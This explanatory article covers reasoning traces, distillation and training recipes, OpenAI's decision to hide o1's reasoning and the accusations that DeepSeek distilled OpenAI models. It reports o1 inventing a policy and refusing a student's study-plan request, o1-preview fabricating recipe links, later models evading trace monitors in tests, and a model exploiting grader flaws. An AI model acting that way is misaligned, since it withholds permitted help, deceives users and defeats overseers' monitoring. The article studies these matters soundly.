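# What exposed reasoning traces and bulk model outputs reveal about how an AI model was trained

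## Reasoning traces, distillation and training methods explained

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It tries an approach, checks intermediate results, and sometimes drops the approach and starts again. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models' answers but keep the traces private.

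Developers hide reasoning traces partly for commercial reasons. A competitor that collects enough of a model's outputs can train its own model on them, which is called distillation, and traces are especially useful for this. That worry contributed to OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning, and it became a public dispute with the claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. But a company can copy what a model can do without learning how its developer trained it.

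### One maths question, from prompt to answer

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude first writes a trace, which a different model condenses into a reasoning summary of five short lines. The summary names Euclid's algorithm (divide, keep the remainder, repeat) and gives three divisions: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The last remainder before zero, 21, is the greatest common divisor. Claude then gives the answer in ordinary text and explains the method.

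The user sees the question, the answer and, on request, a summary of the reasoning trace. Recent Claude models omit the summary by default, and no setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic bills for every token of the trace but not for the tokens of the summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the equivalent guide for GPT, describes the same arrangement and includes a sample bill in which 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were hidden reasoning, or about seven billed tokens for each visible one. Gemini users get "thought summaries", according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Anthropic's responses also carry an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the user's software sends back unchanged in later turns so that the model can continue from it.

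Access to summaries can mean access to nearly all of a model's reasoning steps or only the main one, depending on the company. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) includes two summaries for a problem about the number of orders in which someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas, one piece a day. The summary from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini derives the answer, 210, by two methods and then repeats both under a second heading. The one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 is two sentences and a formula.

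Raw traces can include false starts that a summariser can easily drop. DeepSeek lets users read its model's reasoning, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes part of a trace from an intermediate version of the model. Partway through an algebra problem, the trace breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and then restarts the derivation from the beginning.

An evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests a model for its capabilities or risks, sometimes sees the raw trace. If the model fails a question, the answer alone may not show whether the question was too hard or the model held back. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for granting access to traces. The developer can see everything the user and the evaluator see, plus material that need not appear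 in any output, such as the questions it trained the model on and the program that marked the attempts.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example texts, such as questions with worked solutions, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to each token in the examples. The model learns to produce similar texts, so the quality of the examples matters, whether people or models write them. DeepSeek suspected that human solutions would hold its model back, because training a model only to copy them doesn't reward finding better ones.

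Reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts but no worked solutions. The program or model that does the scoring is called the grader. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 attempts at each question. One rule checks the final answer and another checks the format of the working, but neither checks whether the working is correct. The algorithm then takes each attempt's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the divisor question end in 21 and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of attempts with positive numbers and less likely to produce the rest. DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had had no supervised fine-tuning, and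 its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Distillation and the student's loss

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, this is usually supervised fine-tuning on examples written by the teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes collecting prompts, having the teacher respond to them, and training the student on the pairs. The method goes back to machine translation, where *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) showed that the training step is the same as in ordinary training, except that the teacher generated the text.

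Training needs a number to reduce, which is called the loss. For a teacher's text made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student's loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

where p(y₁) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's first token given the prompt, p(y₂) the probability it assigns to the second given the prompt and the first, and so on. Take the text "GCD = 21" and treat it as three tokens. An untrained student might give "GCD" a probability of 0.5, "=" a probability of 0.8 and "21" a probability of 0.1. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30, or about 3.22. After some training the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and the loss 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.69, or 1.31. Most of the fall comes from the last token, the one the student had been worst at. A student that gave every one of the teacher's tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

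The formula shows why traces are more useful to a student than answers. A student trained on the bare answer practices only producing "21", while one trained on the trace practices every division leading to it and so learns, in the words of Libon and colleagues, "how to decompose the problem". The formula also has no term for the teacher's size, training data or grader, so an engineer can bring the loss close to zero without knowing anything about how the teacher was made.

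Some interfaces reveal output probabilities as well as text, so the student can learn from more than the token the teacher picked. Say the teacher gave "21" a probability of 0.9 and "7" a probability of 0.06. Since 7 also divides both numbers, though it isn't the greatest number that does, its probability gives the student information that the answer alone lacks. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, describes a token-level form of the method in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities at every token. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tested how much a teacher's probabilities can help in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where they trained a speech recogniser on 3% of its usual data. Its accuracy on test data was 44.5% with ordinary labels and 57.0% with the teacher's probabilities instead, close to the 58.9% achieved with the full data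 set.

Distillation is a standard and lawful technique. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude, calls it "widely used and legitimate" and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over permission. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it takes place inside a company or under an open model's permissive licence. The Forum uses the term "adversarial distillation" for a practice that often relies on covert or indirect access and often breaks the developer's terms of use. "Unauthorised distillation" is a more neutral name, because the training can be identical to the authorised kind. The Forum concedes that people also use every method on its list for innocent purposes,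 which makes unauthorised distillation hard to detect.

### Four things that can leak

A single answer reveals the least. Someone who asks the divisor question learns that the answer is 21, but without the explanation they learn nothing that helps with the next pair of numbers. Training on one example also barely changes a student model. Libon and colleagues used 5,231 maths questions to train a small one.

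With enough examples, a student model can gain ability from a teacher's outputs, which is called capability transfer. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, which then reasoned better than the versions that their original makers had tuned to follow instructions. That improvement may be all that many competitors want, but the student's owner cannot tell from its weights how large the teacher was or what data its developer trained it on.

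A separate kind of leak exposes facts about the model, including its size, the hidden instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's prompt, and particular examples from its training data. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can see output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its internal design. Learning these facts doesn't require training a student model, and it doesn't give an outsider the model's abilities, such as its skill at mathematics. A model's size also doesn't determine how it was trained, since two companies could train models of the same size on different questions, with different graders, and get very different results.

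The training recipe is the full set of choices behind a model: the data, tasks, graders, algorithms, settings and order of stages. DeepSeek chose to publish much of the recipe for R1. The company began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. It then did a second round of supervised fine-tuning, on both reasoning and other tasks, and finished with more reinforcement learning. That last stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used a grader trained on preferences between pairs of answers only in the final 400 steps, because with more steps the model began to exploit the grader's flaws. Details like this help a rival avoid a failed run, but they can't be learned from a correct answer about 1071 and 462.

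A rival with R1's published training settings would still have to pay for the computing needed to reproduce its capability. The first version of R1, trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit later raised to 65,536.

These are easy to confuse. The Forum's brief describes outsiders who ask a model to criticise and improve samples of reasoning, thereby "reverse-engineering its problem-solving approach". They learn how the model tackles a problem, which a student model can imitate. That is capability transfer, though the phrase could suggest that they recover the recipe. A trace may also hold clues to the recipe, such as the grader the model trained against, but we need evidence to tell whether it does and how far anyone can trust those clues.

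### Kinds of access

What an outsider can copy or learn depends on what they can see. There are five kinds of access, shown here for the divisor question.

| Access | What the holder has | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The text that ends in 21 | Any user |
| Answers with summaries | The same text and the five-line summary | Users who ask for summaries, where the developer offers them |
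| Full traces | All the working, false starts included | The developer, some evaluators, and anyone who runs a public model such as R1 |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each token, perhaps with those of the runners-up | Users of some interfaces, some evaluators |
| The developer's internal records | Training data, graders, settings, internal test results | The developer, and evaluators in part |

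An interface can reveal probabilities and hide the reasoning trace, or the other way round. Libon and colleagues note that many companies once gave out probabilities freely but have since restricted them because outsiders could use them to extract information about the model.

Evaluators usually get what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, which means they can query the model and read its outputs but cannot inspect its internals. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning traces as an optional extra within black-box access and put output probabilities one level deeper. They treat internal records separately, since a developer can disclose few or many of them. With training data, a developer might reveal little of the recipe by naming only the topics it excluded, or much of it by giving the proportions of the whole data set and explaining how it filtered the material.

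Volume also matters, and Libon and colleagues divide it into two budgets. The query budget is the number of times an outsider can call the model, and the data budget is the number of different prompts the outsider has available to send. Good prompts are expensive to write, so the data budget can run out well before the query budget. Someone with 5,000 questions and 50,000 calls can ask the model each question ten times, discard the incorrect attempts and train only on the rest. The company running the model sees 50,000 requests, any one of which could have come from an ordinary customer.

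## OpenAI hides the reasoning of o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first in a series of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning trace. Programmers who called the models from their own software through OpenAI's API saw only the answer, although OpenAI charged them for every token of the trace. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI advised customers to allow around 25,000 tokens for the reasoning on a single prompt, more than GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, could write in one response.

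Few people could use the models heavily at first. OpenAI limited ChatGPT subscribers to 30 o1-preview messages a week and raised the limit to 50 five days later (OpenAI, 2024, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*). At 50 messages a week, a subscriber would need two years to ask 5,231 questions, the number Libon and colleagues used to train their small student model. An API customer could send 20 requests a minute and finish in under five hours. But OpenAI opened the API only to customers who had already spent $1,000, and it showed them no reasoning.

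### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

The main finding about training in OpenAI's research announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), is that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing for reinforcement learning. Accuracy also rose as the model spent longer on each question. OpenAI plotted both relationships without giving the amounts of computing. It called the training process highly data-efficient but didn't describe the data.

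OpenAI said more about how to get better answers from a finished model. With one attempt per question, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Taking a consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. OpenAI also gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. OpenAI used test cases and a learned scoring function to select the 50 submissions, and this selection accounted for nearly 60 of the model's 213 points. An outsider could infer that OpenAI had a model for scoring answers, but not whether the same model had served as a grader during training.

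The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report from the same day, described the training data in general terms as web pages, open-source datasets, scientific literature, "reasoning data", paywalled material from partner organisations and datasets that OpenAI had made itself. It gave no proportions and omitted nearly all of the training recipe: the questions, the graders, the algorithm, the number of training steps and the order of the stages. Even with the traces hidden, rivals learned that reinforcement learning on long reasoning works and keeps working with more computing, which is valuable to a laboratory deciding which experiments to fund.

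OpenAI published several of o1-preview's traces to show off its reasoning. In one, the model starts a sentence about the degree of a polynomial, breaks off, and works out the degree first. A few examples are of little use for distillation, so OpenAI could advertise the reasoning without giving competitors enough data to train on.

### The reasons in "Hiding the Chains of Thought"

OpenAI explained its decision in two paragraphs of the announcement, under the heading "Hiding the Chains of Thought", starting with how developers can monitor a model through its trace. If the trace is legible and faithful (it reflects how the model actually reaches its answer), a developer can read it to catch problems that the answer conceals, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. But if training penalizes the model whenever its trace mentions manipulation, the model may stop mentioning it and continue to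 manipulate users. OpenAI therefore said that it could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to suit users' preferences.

But an unedited trace may contain offensive or dangerous text, which OpenAI did not want users to see. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the traces, without elaborating on either. It acknowledged that this decision had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

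The system card includes a good example of what monitoring can catch. A user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. In its trace, o1-preview wrote that the model "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It then listed a dozen recipes that did not exist, the first with a link and a friendly description, and nothing in the answer showed that they were made up.

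OpenAI found the case by having GPT-4o check 102,443 of o1-preview's traces and answers for deception. GPT-4o flagged 811, or 0.79%. In 389 of those, the trace contained some evidence that the model had reason to think its answer was wrong. These counts are rough because OpenAI had checked GPT-4o's judgement on only a small set of examples, where it was right 92% of the time. The prompts were also synthetic, so the rate in real conversations could differ.

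### Which reasons require hiding

Monitoring requires a trace that training has not distorted, and someone to read it. OpenAI could have read the traces itself and let users read them too, but showing them to users can lead to pressure to train on them. If o1 wrote something rude about a customer in its trace and the customer complained, the easiest fix would be to train the model not to write such things. After enough of these fixes, the trace would be written to please readers, as the answer is. A company that hides its traces never gets these complaints. This is the best safety argument for hiding them, although a company could get the same benefit by declining to act on the complaints.

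It is also unclear how much OpenAI's training shaped the traces. Elsewhere in the same announcement, OpenAI reported that building its safety policies into the model's reasoning had made the model much harder to misuse. On a set of difficult prompts, including attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to reason about the rules but never penalised a trace for breaking them, though safety training still influenced the traces.

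The traces may show the effects of that training. When OpenAI (2024) updated the system card in December for the full version of o1, it named its method "deliberative alignment" and repeated the deception test. This time GPT-4o flagged only 180 responses, and in 91 of them o1 had invented a policy and withheld something to obey it. One user asked for help with a study plan for a Chinese university. In its trace, o1 decided that writing one would be academic cheating, or "doping", and it gave the user a one-line refusal. Someone who saw only the refusal would reasonably assume that OpenAI had such a rule, but the trace shows that o1 made it up. The trace also suggests that training had taught o1 to look for rules, which is a small clue to how it was trained, although OpenAI had already disclosed the method.

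OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, still described preserving the ability to monitor traces as a core goal of the company's research. It also reported that Astra models could evade the monitors in adversarial tests, mostly ones in which OpenAI had instructed them to try. Hiding traces from users may remove one source of pressure on the traces, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay informative.

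The worry about showing users unaligned text justifies cutting passages out of a trace, but it can't explain why API customers got no summary or why ChatGPT users got such short ones. According to research quoted in Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026), hidden traces can contain hazardous information even when the model refuses to answer. A filter would deal with that, and OpenAI had one from the start, because it trained the model that writes the summaries to leave out disallowed content. In a test on prompts that the model should refuse, only 0.06% of cases had disallowed content in the summary but not in the answer.

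User experience is an even weaker reason to hide the traces. Raw traces are long and messy, and most people would rather not read them, but a button that reveals the trace would solve that problem.

The remaining reason, competitive advantage, does require hiding the reasoning. If OpenAI only filtered out offensive remarks, a competitor could still train a student model on the reasoning steps that remained. If enthusiasts could reveal the reasoning with a button, competitors could too. The terms of use forbid training on it, but OpenAI would have to detect violations first. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other models training on reasoning it had paid to develop, and OpenAI later confirmed this. *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote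 in early 2025 that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". Weil was concerned about competitors copying the model's capabilities. OpenAI protected the training recipe mainly by not publishing it.

OpenAI's safety reasons may still be sincere, since it built a monitor and published its results, including some unflattering ones. But if safety were its only reason, OpenAI could have shown users a filtered trace.

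### Objections from users and researchers

"I'm not at all happy about this policy decision," Willison wrote on the day of the release. He objected that developers who got a bad result from a complicated prompt could not look at o1's reasoning to see where it had gone wrong. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that the summaries in ChatGPT gave only a high-level overview, which made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts.

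Some readers suspected that OpenAI gave the safety argument to hide a commercial motive. In *New reasoning models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user guessed that o1-preview refused to explain its methods because OpenAI had trained it on its own data and did not want others to turn the results into intellectual property. The user's only evidence was the refusals. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted to stop people from copying the reasoning, regardless of what data the model was trained on.

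Safety researchers had a different grievance. Some of them look for weaknesses in AI models by attacking them, which is called red-teaming, and they could no longer see how o1 responded to an attack before it answered. OpenAI began to warn people who tried to find out. Within days of the release, users reported emails telling them that OpenAI had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards", and that they could lose access to the model if they continued. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, relayed the wording from reporting by Ars Technica. ("Strawberry" was o1's code name.)

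One recipient was Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been trying to break the model's safeguards for research. Lodhi's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* quotes his post: "OpenAI, we are researching for good!" Several people, including Riley Goodside of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, said that the phrase "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough to set off OpenAI's detection system. Another user blamed the words "internal reasoning". These users could not see the detection system, so something else in their prompts may have set it off. If they were right, OpenAI was willing to bother many innocent customers to protect the traces.

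Landymore objected more broadly that hiding the reasoning concentrates the work of aligning the model at OpenAI. The brownie case supports this, since nobody outside the company could repeat the test. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote and ran the monitor, and decided which traces to print, replacing parts of them with short descriptions of what the model had been reasoning about.

The best reply is that critics want to read the traces because the traces are candid, and showing them to the public would put pressure on OpenAI to make them less so. Readers might also trust the traces too much. OpenAI itself called it an open research question whether they accurately reflect a model's thinking. These are fair reasons to withhold traces from the public, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from outside safety researchers, who could read them under a confidentiality agreement. Those researchers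 would not push OpenAI to make the traces politer, and they are unlikely to train a competing model.

### How display policies changed after DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its full reasoning traces visible, and OpenAI soon came under pressure to show more. OpenAI staff held a question-and-answer session on Reddit around the start of February. According to *o3-mini early days*, a digest of the session, they promised a "much more helpful and detailed" view of the reasoning and said R1 had changed their minds. They also named distillation as the obstacle. Weil, whose remark about distillation comes from the same period, added that power users wanted the full reasoning and that OpenAI would look for a balance.

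The new version, released on 6 February for a model called o3-mini, still did not show the raw trace. An OpenAI representative told Jackson that the raw text remained hidden because it was hard to understand. A further processing step simplified the text, removed unsafe passages and translated the result into the user's language. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called the new version "a big step closer" to the raw reasoning, in a post quoted by Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). Brown also recalled that when OpenAI briefed people before o1's release, watching the reasoning live was usually what convinced them that the model mattered.

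The change is useful evidence about why OpenAI first hid the reasoning. OpenAI could have shown longer traces, filtered and tidied, in September 2024, and nothing about monitoring or unsafe text had changed by February. But a competitor was now giving away its model's reasoning, so competition, which had been a reason to hide the traces, became a reason to show more of them.

Unlike OpenAI, Google showed the raw traces of its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Both replaced the traces with summaries in May 2025, Anthropic when it released Claude 4. So for a few months in early 2025, anyone could collect full traces from both companies as well as from DeepSeek, and people who saved them still have them.

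In August 2025, OpenAI made an exception to its policy when it released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. It could not hide their reasoning, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer can read every token it writes. OpenAI said it had not directly trained the traces to look acceptable, and it advised developers to filter them before showing them to customers. In 2024, the monitoring argument had seemed to rule out making such undistorted traces public. However, the gpt-oss models were weaker than OpenAI's best, so it had less to lose if competitors trained on them.

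At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still provide summaries instead of raw traces for their leading models. Models that anyone can download, including R1 and gpt-oss, provide full traces.

OpenAI now says more openly that it hides the reasoning to prevent copying. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls the hidden traces "protected reasoning" and warns that extracting them can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published two months later, presents this as a safety problem, particularly for cybersecurity, because a student model could acquire a teacher's skill at breaking into computer systems without the teacher's safeguards. In a supporting experiment by OpenAI on programming and defensive security tasks, students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on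 summaries. That account comes from *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026).

Unlike the monitoring argument, this one requires hiding the reasoning, because the harm comes from the same copying that threatens OpenAI's business. Both motives support hiding it, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much weight OpenAI gives to each.

O'Shei, a software developer, accepts that traces are not always reliable but thinks the policy is wrong. Customers pay for the tokens, and many now use models as agents that carry out long tasks unsupervised. The first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions is often in its trace, and a customer who can't read the trace may find out only after the agent has done something destructive. OpenAI has since tightened the restrictions. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API now discards the hidden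 reasoning that came after it, so that nobody can use the altered conversation to extract the reasoning.

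## DeepSeek-R1 and the claim that it was distilled from OpenAI

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and let anyone download it. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. By the end of the month, OpenAI and a White House official had both suggested that DeepSeek achieved this partly by distilling OpenAI's models. Three US agencies made the accusation in more detail in September 2026.

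People who say that DeepSeek distilled R1 from OpenAI may mean that its staff collected outputs from OpenAI's models, that it trained R1 on those outputs, or that it found out how OpenAI trained o1. A company can collect outputs without training on them.

### The recipe DeepSeek published

The fullest account of R1's training is in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature*, and its long supplement, *Supplementary Information for: DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025).

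DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, which it had trained only to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. (V3, the chatbot that DeepSeek released in December 2024, is V3-Base after further training.) DeepSeek says the text came from web pages and e-books and that it did not deliberately add model-generated text. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". DeepSeek therefore trained V3-Base on some OpenAI outputs, whether or not it used more of them in later training.

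DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone. The training questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily mark them. For the rest, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer or ran the model's code against test cases. R1-Zero wrote every attempt itself, so there was no obvious way for another model's reasoning to enter at this stage.

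R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were unpleasant to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English partway through. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples, which it calls "cold-start" data. According to the supplement, R1-Zero wrote several traces for each question, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek also used V3 to tidy the text and translate the traces that mixed languages. As a result, R1 often writes "I" in its traces, where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person.

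A few thousand traces from o1 would have been very useful to DeepSeek, and its first description of R1's training didn't rule them out. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists prompting models directly for detailed answers with reflection and verification among the ways DeepSeek had explored to gather starting examples, but it doesn't name the models. Fine-tuning on the starting examples raised V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. That result is consistent with the Nature version, in which R1-Zero supplied the traces, because R1-Zero scored 77.9% and models trained on another model's outputs often score lower than that model. It would also be consistent with traces from o1. But DeepSeek had little need for o1's traces, because R1-Zero was already about as good as o1 at competition mathematics.

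DeepSeek ran another round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language. This round raised the AIME score to 74.0%. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to write several answers to each of a large set of questions and kept the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. Where no simple rule could check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples.

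DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly by reusing V3's fine-tuning data. If DeepSeek bought answers from GPT-4o in bulk, they are most likely to be among these examples, which did not have to come from R1's predecessors. In its report on V3, DeepSeek said that an earlier model, V2.5, had written the non-reasoning answers and that human annotators had checked them. Outsiders cannot confirm this because DeepSeek has not published the fine-tuning data for R1 or V3. The general examples made up 22% of R1's fine-tuning set by number but only about 6% by tokens, because they were short.

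The last stage was more reinforcement learning, partly with a grader trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. It trained a separate safety grader on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, but didn't name the model that wrote those answers. This stage mostly improved general helpfulness and did little for mathematics. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

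DeepSeek thus used V3 to clean up R1's starting examples, check some of its answers and supply the preferences for one of its graders. If OpenAI's answers shaped V3, some of that influence reached R1, even if R1's own training data contained nothing from OpenAI. Where V3's training data came from therefore matters as much as where R1's came from, but it has received far less attention.

### January 2025: the first accusations

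David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News on 28 January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He didn't describe the evidence. OpenAI, which held the relevant records, made weaker claims. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek, and told other reporters that it was reviewing the matter.

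The most concrete claim came from Bloomberg, which reported that in the autumn of 2024 security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud provider, had seen people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. DeepSeek was developing R1 at the time. But Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft published nothing about it. The data also would not have included o1's reasoning traces, because the API did not return them.

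One piece of evidence that outsiders could check is that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which users noticed when it came out in December 2024. A model might well do this if it was trained on purchased ChatGPT answers, or on web pages full of text in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek later confirmed that V3-Base's training data included OpenAI-generated answers from such pages. V3's use of the name is evidence that it learned from OpenAI's text, but not that DeepSeek collected the text on purpose.

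### OpenAI's memo to Congress

OpenAI made a fuller accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It also released the memo to the public, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

OpenAI's most specific claims appear in a Reuters report carried by The News. OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hide the source of requests. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". Neither claim comes with account records, code samples or an explanation of how OpenAI knew who had written the code. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer,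 did not immediately respond to Reuters.

These claims are about collecting outputs. OpenAI is well placed to make them because it can see who is querying its models and from where, but it cannot see what happens to the outputs afterwards. The memo is also mostly about a later period. In Bloomberg's account, printed in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" and of extracting results to train the next generation of R1. Code for masking requests in 2025 would be poor evidence about the training data of a model released that January.

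Once the memo was public, some people in Washington treated the original accusation as settled. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, another think tank, wrote in testimony to the committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". He cited DeepSeek's own paper, which he said described using external data to improve R1. The paper does describe using web pages and programming problems from competition sites, which could be called external data. But it doesn't describe collecting outputs from a competitor's model at any stage, so it can't support the claim that DeepSeek did so.

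A week after that hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, extended the accusation to Chinese companies in general. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused them of extracting capabilities from American models and releasing copies that appear to match the originals at a fraction of the cost.

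### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

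According to the agencies, the companies collecting the outputs sent some requests through the American companies' own APIs and others through cloud providers or through aggregators, which resell access to many models and obscure who sent a request. They also used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies add that these companies extracted reasoning traces and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked.

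According to the advisory, DeepSeek ran an organised campaign from late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. The advisory lists 12 American models that it says DeepSeek distilled to train "R1 and V3", and the skills DeepSeek sought, including legal work, creative writing, answering questions and acting as an agent. The listed skills do not include mathematics or competitive programming, the subjects R1 became known for, though the advisory's opening summary does mention "reasoning capabilities".

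The accusations against the other companies are similar. Moonshot took "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and from GPT-4o for Kimi K2. Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025, partly to improve its models' software engineering. MiniMax trained M2 on outputs from Claude and Gemini, and even tried to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to treat itself as a MiniMax product. StepFun used GPT and Claude models to improve Step 4's coding, and Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

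The agencies' account of DeepSeek is much more specific than anything Sacks or OpenAI had said about R1, but it is still assertion. It includes no request logs, sample prompts or account details, and no comparison between collected outputs and DeepSeek's training data. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, and these agencies may have seen records from several American companies at once. But readers can't tell which claims rest on intercepted communications, which on the companies' logs and which on inference.

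The agencies infer at least one important claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. But the size of a campaign doesn't show how much of the material went into training. Billions of tokens would be a trivial addition to the 14.8 trillion that V3-Base was trained on, but a large share of a fine-tuning set like R1's, which had about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Whether distillation was the core of R1 or a minor ingredient depends on where DeepSeek used the data, if it did, and the agencies don't specify this.

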